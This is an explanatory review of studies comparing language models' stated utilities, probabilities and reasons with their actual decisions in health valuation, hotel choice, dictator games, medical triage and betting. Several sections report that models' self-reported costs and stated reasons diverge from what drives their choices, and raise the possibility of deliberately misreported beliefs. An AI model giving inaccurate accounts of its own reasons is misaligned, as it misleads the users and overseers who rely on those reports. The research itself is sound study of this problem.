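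Health economics already has a benchmark for models' utility estimates. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* assigns a numerical value to each health state, which is described by one of five levels of severity on each of five dimensions, such as mobility and pain. The values come from interviews in which members of the public traded length of life against health. Someone who considers ten years in a health state as good as seven years in full health gives that state a value of 0.7.

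Nobody appears to have published a comparison between a language model's values for states of health and a published set of people's values. The nearest study, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, had GPT-4 predict the treatment choices of 50 synthetic patients, generated from real cancer patients' answers, but it gives no values for states of health. Researchers making a proper comparison would also have to check that the model had not memorized the published values.

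### Choosing between life stories

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, guarded against memorization by using a survey whose results were still unpublished. They showed Americans pairs of fictional life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story covered the person's work, family, friendships, hobbies, income and age at death.

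The researchers started with 28 basic stories. They randomly set the age at death between 60 and 90, raised or lowered household income by up to a third, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work. Because these changes were random, their effects can be separated from the appeal of the rest of the story. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match the US adult population. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it that it was an adult American. It answered each pair twice, once with a single letter and once after reasoning.

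Nobody had published the survey's results, so GPT-5.4 can't have copied them. It could still have drawn on older research into how people value longer lives. Relying on that research would not make its estimates worse here, but it might make them worse on a question nobody has studied.

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time without reasoning and 68% with it, so it predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is easier than it sounds, because a model can do it by always picking the more popular option. If 80% of people prefer one life, two people picked at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that picks that life agrees with 80% of people. People are also inconsistent. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they saw a pair again four weeks later, compared with 92%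 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 94% with it.

Abdel Haq and colleagues separated these effects with a statistical model in which everyone sometimes answers at random. They estimated that people answer at random 30% of the time, and that GPT-5.4 identifies the life most people truly prefer in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it. However, the data would fit any accuracy from the mid-60s to 100%.

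The trade-offs are a harder test. The researchers measured them by dividing each attribute's effect on choices by income's effect. Randomness in people's answers weakens both effects by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio. The coefficients imply the following differences between model and human trade-offs.

| Attribute, relative to income | GPT-5.4 without reasoning | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
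|---|---|---|
| Longevity | about 45% higher | about 125% higher |
| Hardship at work | about 30% lower | about 75% higher |

GPT-5.4's trade-offs differ from people's by clearly more than chance only for longevity, and only when the model uses reasoning. The other differences could be due to chance, partly because the human estimates are imprecise, so the study doesn't show that GPT-5.4's trade-offs equal people's. If Americans would give up $2,000 of yearly income for another year of life, GPT-5.4's choices would suggest about $2,900 without reasoning and about $4,500 with it. A health agency that relied on the $4,500 figure could approve treatments that cost more than twice what the public thinks they are worth.

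Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting choices but worse at estimating trade-offs. This is possible because a model that overvalues longevity still picks the life most people prefer whenever one story is much more attractive than the other. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reasoning draws attention to a story's most striking features, while weighing income against years of life depends more on intuition.

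They also estimated the appeal of each basic story in units of income, leaving aside the details they had randomized. People's valuations explained 84% of the variation in GPT-5.4's valuations when the model answered without reasoning and 58% when it used reasoning. But the order of the two stories affected its direct choices about five times as much as people's, and in the opposite direction. The analysis corrects for this order bias, but a single answer from the model still includes it.

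### One average for many people

The researchers estimate that, on average, a fifth of people truly prefer the less popular life in a pair. GPT-5.4 gives nearly the same answer every time, so its answers don't reflect this disagreement, and a model that always picks the more popular life gets the preference wrong for everyone who prefers the other one.

Giving GPT-5.4 more information about each respondent did not bring its choices or trade-offs meaningfully closer to people's. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested one version with each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and another that added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as longevity, money and risk. The study therefore supports using GPT-5.4 for a rough estimate of what Americans prefer on average, but not for advising an individual American on which life to choose.

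Reusens and colleagues compared the values that language models put on hotel features with those that Masiero and colleagues reported in a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel. The models had no information about the user. All amounts are in Hong Kong dollars.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
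| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Gemini's utilities are the closest overall, but they would still lead to different bookings from those of the average person in the 2015 study. That person would pay HK$500 extra for a harbour view, but Gemini would not. All three models would pay HK$300 extra for a refundable booking, which is more than that person would pay. Reusens and colleagues treat the human figures as a reference point rather than the truth, which is sensible because the figures describe one hotel a decade earlier. Adjusting them for inflation led to similar findings.

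When prompts included some information about the user, the models exaggerated the differences between types of traveller. In the 2015 study, business travellers valued every feature about 25% more than leisure travellers did. When the prompt described a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini picked the cheaper room every time, and GPT-4o and Llama did so in more than 95% of cases. When it described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to HK$92,562.

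That figure is partly an artefact of the method, which divides the effect of a feature by the effect of price. If someone else pays, price has almost no effect, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous result. A student on a tight budget is also an extreme kind of leisure traveller. But the value of club access also rose about sixfold for Llama, eightfold for GPT-4o and tenfold for Gemini after three examples of past bookings in which the user chose the more expensive room. Three bookings are weak evidence of such extreme tastes, especially as the more expensive room may have been better in other ways.

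### Sharing a sum of money

In the *dictator game*, one player offers another a share of a sum of money. If the other player rejects the offer, the first player keeps everything, so a selfish player offers nothing. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave the first player's role to ten open models, most of them small. Most models offered close to half the money, but Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

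The researchers then estimated how strongly each model dislikes inequality. If *p* is the share offered, its value to the first player is

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − α × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β × max(2*p* − 1, 0).

The second term, weighted by α, penalizes keeping more than half, and the third, weighted by β, penalizes giving away more than half. Cook and colleagues cite human averages equivalent to about 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β. With $100 to share and an α of 0.42, keeping everything is worth 100 − 42 = 58 and an equal split is worth 50, so the player keeps everything. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the estimated α is about 1.48, which makes keeping everything worth −48. Of the nine models with estimates, all except Maverick had values well above both human averages.

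The size of these estimates deserves little trust. The method assumes that the probability of an offer is proportional to exp(*v*(*p*)/λ), where λ measures randomness. The probabilities therefore depend only on (2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ, and these two quantities can't determine the three unknowns α, β and λ. For example, α = 1.5, β = 1 and λ = 0.3 predict the same offers as α = 2.5, β = 2.5 and λ = 0.6. The offers do show that α exceeds 0.5 for any model that favours an equal split over keeping everything, which puts those models above the human average by an unknown amount.

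The offers depended on which role the prompt gave the model and how it described that role. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% when it advised the first player, but offered about 45% when it took that player's place. Mistral Small 3.1 also recommended about 1% as an adviser. As the player, it offered 44% when the prompt described it in the third person, but only 16% when the prompt addressed it directly. Having a model play the game therefore doesn't show what it would recommend.

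Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount of *p*, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The best offer for a selfish player is again zero. The models' offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The models could still be consistent, because someone who would share $100 with a stranger has no reason to give a financial institution half of a currency holding. People in experiments have also been less generous when the other party is more distant. Without people's answers to the same disguised question, we can't tell whether the models changed their offers more than people would.

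Some of the generosity may come from recalled research. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but not in the dictator game, where a player whose offer is rejected keeps everything.

### A familiar answer to a familiar puzzle

A model can also give a human-looking number without responding to the problem as people do. The St. Petersburg game, a puzzle from the eighteenth century, is a good test of this. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize:

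½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. With some randomness in the output, 26 gave a finite amount, with a median of $10. With randomness minimized, 25 did, with a median of $20. On this question alone, most of the models' answers resemble those of cautious people.

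The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the expected prize to $21. People should pay the same or less for this version, because it removes the largest prizes and adds nothing. But 26 of the 28 models bid $21 when sampled with some randomness, and 25 did when randomness was minimized. Since the median bid for the original game was $10, at least 11 models must have bid more for the worse game. This is a mistake even if people would make it too. The models probably give a conventional answer when the expected prize is infinite and calculate the expected prize when it is finite.

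Other changes had a similar effect. When the models had $10,000 for 100 games, about half bid $100 a game, the most they could afford. In another test, the models' total wealth was either $100 or $10,000. Only five models raised their bids moderately with wealth, as Huang and colleagues would expect people to do, while 13 bid nearly everything they had. Models given occupations ranging from sorting farm produce to managing computer systems rarely raised their bids steadily with income.

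The researchers based their idea of a human response on earlier research rather than putting these questions to people, so their counts of "human-like" models are less certain than the finding about the 20-toss game. They also turned reasoning off where they could and asked for only a number. Models that reason first might notice that the shorter game is worse.

With randomness minimized, adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt raised the number of human-like results in the four altered versions from 13 to 27 out of 112. Most results did not change category. The life-story study is less exposed to this problem because it measured how choices changed as income and longevity varied. But it covered only deaths between ages 60 and 90 and incomes within a third of a typical level. Even a close match in that range would be weak evidence about how GPT-5.4 would value a treatment that saves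 a child.

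## Whether decisions agree with the stated numbers

A model can state an accurate probability and then make a decision that doesn't reflect it. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, then check whether the two are consistent. The probability alone can't settle this, because a decision also depends on how bad each possible error would be. A doctor may reasonably order a scan for a patient with a 5% risk of disease if missing the disease would be far worse than an unnecessary scan. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that work without knowing how much weight the model gives each kind of error.

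### Tests that work without knowing the costs

The first condition is that the decision should add no information about the truth once we know the stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses heart disease in 40 patients and clears the other 60. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about each patient's risk, the model can't distinguish the sick patients from the healthy ones, so about 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 should be ill. If 24 of the 40 and only six of the 60 are ill, the model must have used information that the stated probability left out, even though that probability is perfectly calibrated for these patients.

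The second condition is that decisions should move consistently towards diagnosing illness as the stated probability of illness rises. With only two possible diagnoses, this means the share of patients diagnosed as ill should never fall. But the models could also defer, and it isn't obvious whether deferring more often moves them towards an illness diagnosis or away from it. Yamin and colleagues therefore score each action from 0 to 1 by how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy.

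Suppose the scores are 0 for clearing a patient, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing illness. If a model clears 70% of the patients in a low-probability group and defers on 30%, the average score is 0.15. If it clears 20% of the next group, defers on 60% and diagnoses illness in 20%, the average is 0.5, so the decisions have shifted in the right direction. A program searches for the scores that maximize the smallest rise in the average between neighbouring groups, and a model fails only if no scores put the group averages in the right order.

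The tests do assume that the costs don't vary from patient to patient. Without this assumption, suitable costs could explain any set of decisions.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that the number is the model's real belief. Yamin and colleagues show that a model passes both exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational decision maker who believes the stated numbers. But a decision maker with different beliefs could behave the same way. For example, a model could diagnose illness whenever its real belief exceeds 0.5 but always report the square of that belief, so that its reported number at the cutoff is 0.25. Its numbers and decisions would match those of an honest model that diagnoses illness above 0.25 because it treats a missed illness as three times as bad as a false alarm. Both models pass, because squaring loses no information and keeps the patients in the same order.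 For the same reason, the tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used real patient records for two tasks, structural heart disease and diabetes, and statistical models built by a pediatrics expert for the other two, fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 patients per task, with five repetitions.

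All 16 combinations of task and model failed the first condition. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies did not help. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition twice, once from the stated probability alone and once from the probability and the model's action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error of the prediction, averaged over the four tasks.

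| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

Two of the intervals include zero, so the average improvement for those models could be due to chance. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed the first condition on diabetes even though its action did not improve the prediction, which suggests the test detects very small discrepancies.

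Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is fair as an average, but the discrepancies vary a lot by task. For heart disease, knowing the action reduced prediction error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1. For crying, it made the predictions for DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. About half of Llama's total comes from diabetes, where the reduction was about 30%. A hospital would need to run the test on its own task before treating a model's probability as a summary of the model's reasons.

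The models did better on the second condition. In nine of the 16 combinations, the average score clearly rose with every step up in stated probability. Six others were consistent with decisions that sometimes stayed the same as the probability rose, and only Llama's decisions on fever clearly moved in the wrong direction. None of the models strictly met the condition for diabetes. Decisions therefore usually move in the same direction as the stated probabilities, even when those probabilities leave out something that affects the decision.

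### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single underlying belief could account for many different answers from a model, treating each answer as a noisy reading of that belief. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. In the first domain, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result.

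Three of the 16 questions were about likelihood. The model answered with a number, with a phrase on a five-step scale, and by picking one of five ranges. The other 13 called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

The researchers then gave each case a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's belief. If *P* is the probability that the model answers yes to a particular decision question, they assumed that

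log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α + β × log(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where α and β are fixed for each question and β is positive. A stronger belief therefore always makes a yes more likely, and nothing else about the case matters. After fitting this formula to one set of cases, they took new cases, inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers, and predicted the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse.

The score is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, counting only pairs that the model had answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and those for less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number (a second belief) for each case did not noticeably improve the scores.

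Asking 16 questions to learn one belief is inefficient, so Smolin and Wilder also tested how well the stated probability predicts on its own. For the best models, it recovered over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers, while weaker models' stated probabilities recovered much less. Predictive power here means the score above 0.5. For example, if all the other answers together scored 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

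### The same cutoff in three forms

A model's stated numbers can predict its decisions even when the decisions don't follow from them arithmetically. To test whether they do follow, Smolin and Wilder posed the same decision in three forms. In the first, failing to screen a patient who has kidney disease is *r* times as bad as screening a healthy one. By the same calculation as for the student who may drop out, the model should screen when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). The second form was a bet that gains *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, which is worth taking above the same cutoff. The third form stated the cutoff directly. They used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for *r*, which give cutoffs of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

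GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the nine models, switched decisions close to the instructed cutoff in all three forms. Weaker models switched further from the cutoff, and their switching points depended on the form, which is a framing effect. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action. Smolin and Wilder note that caution about betting could be a reasonable preference. Even so, if a weaker model states a probability of 25%, applying a 20% cutoff to that number won't reliably give the decision the model itself would make.

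In one study, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each case five separate times and gave a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities and decisions also usually predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. A model's belief therefore depends partly on the conversation, so a probability taken from one conversation may poorly describe the model's belief in another.

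### Why the two studies are compatible

The two studies measured different things, so Smolin and Wilder's better-sounding results don't contradict the 16 failures out of 16. A number can predict most of a model's other answers and still leave out some information about which patients are ill. Rounding alone can cause this. Suppose half of the patients have a 0.27 risk and the other half a 0.33 risk, and the model can tell them apart but writes 0.3 for everyone. With a cutoff at 0.3, its decisions separate the two groups perfectly. The number therefore fails the first condition, even though it is always within 0.03 of the true risk.

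Separate conversations have a similar effect. If a model reasons to an estimate of 0.2 in one conversation and 0.4 in another, its decision in the second conversation reflects information that the first estimate doesn't.

If noise of this kind explains the failures, they should shrink when a better measure of belief replaces the single number. Smolin and Wilder tested this using the belief inferred from all 16 answers. For highly capable models, the decisions then contained little further information about the truth, less than 5% on a measure scaled by how common the event was. The test was too easy to pass, because the researchers inferred the belief partly from the decision they were testing. The two studies also used different models, and GPT-5.6 Terra is newer than any in the medical study. Together, the studies suggest that a capable model's stated probability is a good but slightly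 noisy measure of whatever its decisions depend on.

### Wrong numbers and unused numbers

When the correct probability is known and the prompt states the losses, researchers can also measure how much loss each kind of fault causes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split the total loss into two parts. The first is the loss from following the stated probability instead of the correct one. The second is the loss from taking an action other than the one the stated probability implies.

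Suppose the correct probability of an illness is 0.3, a false alarm does 2 units of harm and a miss does 8, so the cutoff for treatment is 0.2. Treating the patient has an expected harm of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and not treating has an expected harm of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If a model states a probability of 0.15, that probability implies not treating, so the first part of the loss is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0. If the model treats the patient anyway, the second part is −1.0 and the total is zero, because treating was the better decision despite the stated probability.

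Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case. They requested the probability and the decision in separate conversations. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning lost nothing at any cutoff. The same was true of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. With more features, these models did worse, mainly because their probabilities were wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning did badly even on the easy problems, mainly because its decisions didn't follow from the probabilities it gave.

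To find out why GPT-5.5's actions sometimes didn't match its stated probabilities, the researchers gave it the probability and asked only for the action. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the action the probability implied, so its mismatches elsewhere probably arose because it based its decisions on a different estimate from the one it reported. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action only 87.0% to 89.9% of the time, so some of its mismatches were failures to apply a cutoff.

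### Costs that models report and costs that their decisions imply

When the prompt doesn't state costs, researchers can infer them from the model's decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* did this for the same four medical tasks and models as the study by Yamin and colleagues, where deferring is a third option with its own cost.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 4 and deferring has a loss of 0.5. If *p* is the stated probability of illness, the expected loss is 1 − *p* for diagnosing illness, 4*p* for clearing the patient and 0.5 for deferring. Clearing has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 0.125, diagnosing illness when *p* is above 0.5, and deferring in between. Inferring the losses from a model's decisions reverses this calculation. If a model stops clearing patients at 0.125 and starts diagnosing illness at 0.5, its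 loss from deferring must be half its loss from a false alarm, and its loss from a miss must be 0.5/0.125 = 4 times its loss from a false alarm.

Real decisions don't switch so sharply from one action to another, so the researchers assumed that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−expected cost). They then used a program to find the costs that make the observed decisions most likely.

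The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. They then counted how often each model's decision had the lowest expected cost given its stated probability, first using the costs it reported and then the inferred ones. For the last column, they repeated the inference after adding the model's own probability, taken from a separate conversation, to the decision prompt.

| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, probability in prompt |
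|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' reported costs describe their decisions poorly. The costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its decisions less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random. All four models tended to overstate how much worse they considered a miss than a false alarm. Asking about costs for a specific patient instead of the task in general did not consistently help.

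The inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because the program chose them to fit the decisions, but there are so few costs to adjust that this probably explains little of the gap. A bigger problem is that some models almost always deferred. Any set of costs that puts a low cost on deferring will match those decisions, so a match is little evidence of how the model weighs misses against false alarms. Adding random noise to the stated probabilities barely changed the inferred ratios, but a consistent distortion, such as a model stating the square of its real belief, would still lead to the wrong costs.

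Adding a probability to the prompt gave the models information, but it also made them defer less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. When the researchers supplied the correct probabilities, the actual benefits had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the predicted benefits, which were largest where the models' own numbers had harmed decisions most. The correlation rose to 0.75 once the prediction allowed for the change in the implied penalty.

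The study also tested whether models adopt costs on request, by putting a set of costs in the prompt and inferring the costs again from the new decisions. The inferred cost ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, though it moved away from it in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it moved away in 25% and fell short more often. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move away from the target.

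Newer models seem to follow stated error penalties better, judging by GPT-5.6 Terra's switching points and the results for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Neither study asked models to report how they weigh errors themselves, so we don't know whether self-reports have improved too. For now, a user who wants a miss to count four times as much as a false alarm should say so in the prompt and check the resulting decisions, because the model's own report of how it weighs them is not reliable.

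### Accepting contracts and placing bets

In the medical tasks, nothing happens to the model if it is wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested decisions with a running score in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models contracts to write short programs. A model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a faulty one. Each model went through 512 series of nine contracts, which the researchers assembled so that it could fulfil half of the contracts. In a single reply, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It saw the result of each accepted contract before the next offer.

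All the models were overconfident. Even after eight contracts, their stated chances of success averaged more than 50%, although they could fulfil only half of the contracts. But their decisions matched their stated chances well. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the cutoff in stated chance that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and nearly all decisions were consistent with it.

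They used these cutoffs to calculate utilities for money. A model at its cutoff is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if the cutoff is *p* and the profit so far is *w*,

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

We can set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If a model with no profit yet accepts a one-dollar bet only when the probability of winning is above 0.7, then 0.7 + 0.3 × *u*(−1) = 0, which gives *u*(−1) ≈ −2.33. Losing a dollar is then more than twice as bad as gaining one is good. By this calculation, every model was risk-averse.

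The good fit is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers chose the cutoffs to fit the decisions after they were made. A model that accepted 95% of its contracts would score at least 95% with a cutoff of zero. The researchers also told models in the prompt to decline any contract they weren't confident about, so some of the apparent risk aversion may come from following that instruction.

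Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions are harder to explain by its stated chances of success. After a few failures, it accepted only about half of the contracts, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. But its stated chances fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion, which makes a small drop in confidence change many decisions. It could also mean that the failures affected the decisions directly and the stated chances only a little.

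Models did much worse when they had to bet against a market. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 for probabilities on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market's probability, gave them $100 to bet, and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases.

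The correct side of a bet is sometimes the less likely one. A model that gives an event a 0.62 chance when the market gives it 0.75 should bet against it, because a bet on the event costs 75 cents per dollar of payout and is worth only 62 cents by the model's estimate. Pal and colleagues checked that the models understood betting by having them bet on a fair coin at unfair odds, and all except Gemma 2 consistently picked the right side. But the two sides of a fair coin are equally likely, so this check wouldn't catch a model that always bets on the outcome it thinks is more likely, a mistake that could explain many of the wrong bets. The models usually picked the same side when the researchers changed how much the models should care about large losses, so the bets weren't simply random.

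Pal and colleagues also let models search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure, and challenged their answers to other questions to see whether they would back down. Less confident models generally searched more and backed down more, but the relationship was only moderate.

Across all these tests, how well a model was calibrated correlated only weakly with whether it acted on its numbers (0.17 on average). Accuracy on the task correlated more strongly (0.51). Seven models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but calibration can't replace a direct test of whether decisions follow the numbers.

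*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when wrong answers were penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, for example, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. The models' stated confidence was informative enough to support a good rule for when to abstain, but the models mostly kept answering even when the penalties were high. Applying the cutoff to their stated confidence would have lost far fewer points than letting the models decide.

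### The reasons given for choosing a hotel

Many users never see a number and rely on the reasons a model gives in words. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, compared such reasons with what influenced the models' choices. They had each of 12 models choose among five invented hotels 3,024 times. They randomly varied the order of the list and the hotels' features, including guest rating, price, number of reviews and chain membership, so a difference in how often the models recommended hotels with and without a feature can be attributed to that feature.

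A guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised the chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. The researchers calculated each feature's share of the total influence by dividing its largest effect by the sum of the largest effects for all features. They also counted how often each feature appeared in the models' stated reasons.

The two rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 depending on the model. The largest gaps involved minor features. A hotel's position in the list had 4.1% of the influence, but models cited it in at most 0.7% of their reasons. Being listed first was worth about as much as a $12 cut in the nightly price. One model mentioned chain membership in 55% of its reasons, although it had only 2.0% of the influence across all the models.

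How often a model mentions a feature is a crude measure of how much weight it claims to give that feature, because it may mention that a hotel belongs to a chain just to describe the hotel. The absence of list position from the stated reasons is more informative, since no user would accept "it came first" as a reason, and someone reading the reasons could not discover that position affected the recommendation. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, being listed first raised the chance of a recommendation by about 26 percentage points, nearly as much as the best guest rating did on average.

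### Agreement without causation

When a model states a number in one conversation and decides in another, the number can't have caused the decision, because it wasn't in the text the model saw when it decided. Any agreement must come from something the two conversations share, such as the description of the patient and what the model learned in training. Such agreement is enough to predict the model's decisions on similar cases, but it doesn't show whether a different number would have changed the decision.

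In the contract experiment, the model stated the chance of success just before its decision in the same reply, so the estimate could have affected the decision. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that a model's stated confidence depends more on how committed it is to an answer than on whether the answer is correct. If stated confidence mostly reflects commitment, it will agree with the model's decisions whether or not it influences them.

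The hotel experiment offers a small test of whether a model's stated reason influences its choice. Models normally named a hotel before giving the reason, so the reason could not affect the choice. When Baig and colleagues had them write the reason first, no feature's average effect changed by more than 0.8 percentage points, though changes in individual choices could have cancelled out.

Numbers in the prompt can affect a model's decisions. GPT-5.5 with reasoning chose the right action when Sun and colleagues supplied the probability, and the models in the medical tasks became more decisive when the prompt included their own earlier estimates. Neither result shows that a number has the same effect when the model writes it in its own reply.

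## Whether stated preferences affect behaviour in other tasks

When a model estimates a patient's risk and then decides whether to order a scan, the estimate and the decision concern the same patient. People often want to draw wider conclusions from a utility. For example, a model whose choices rank one country's people above another's might also give biased advice about foreign aid, or do worse work for a charity in the lower-ranked country. Either would be *transfer*, in which a preference measured in one kind of task affects behaviour in another. Mazeika and colleagues tested only limited transfer with their open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, because the model still just had to name a favourite.

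### Working for a preferred outcome

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, first chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and government policies. In the first three areas, each outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted at least 88.9% of the choices left out of the fitting, for every model in every area.

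The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and Chinese-to-English translations. The researchers presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except that one named an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which of the two texts was better, without knowing which outcome went with which text.

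Across 8,400 pairs, the texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. If the preferences motivated the models, these texts should have won well over half the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for them.

This result would mean little if the judges couldn't recognize better work, or if nothing in the prompt could affect quality. The researchers therefore ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and judging method.

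| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Call for effort against no call for effort | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The call for effort, which stressed how important the competition was and how well the model had to perform, reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Harmful outcomes made the work worse, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals.

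Preferences could still have a small effect. The interval extends to 53.6%, which is 3.6 points above chance, compared with almost 27 points for the call for effort. Grant abstracts came closest to showing an effect, with a win rate of 53.8% and an interval from 49.5% to 58.3%. Abstracts written for preferred outcomes were also about five words longer, compared with 14 for the call for effort. The five-word difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested.

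### Ceilings and disbelief

The models probably weren't already doing their best for both outcomes, because the call for effort got better work out of the same models on the same tasks. Texts written for preferred outcomes also won only 48.6% of the time against texts from the version without the call for effort, which had clear room for improvement.

That comparison is hard to interpret because the prompt without the call for effort also promised something good, a treatment at a children's hospital. A further comparison used a baseline prompt that promised nothing. Essays written for higher-utility outcomes did no better against this baseline than essays written for lower-utility ones, and even promising to save 1,000 people did not produce better essays. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

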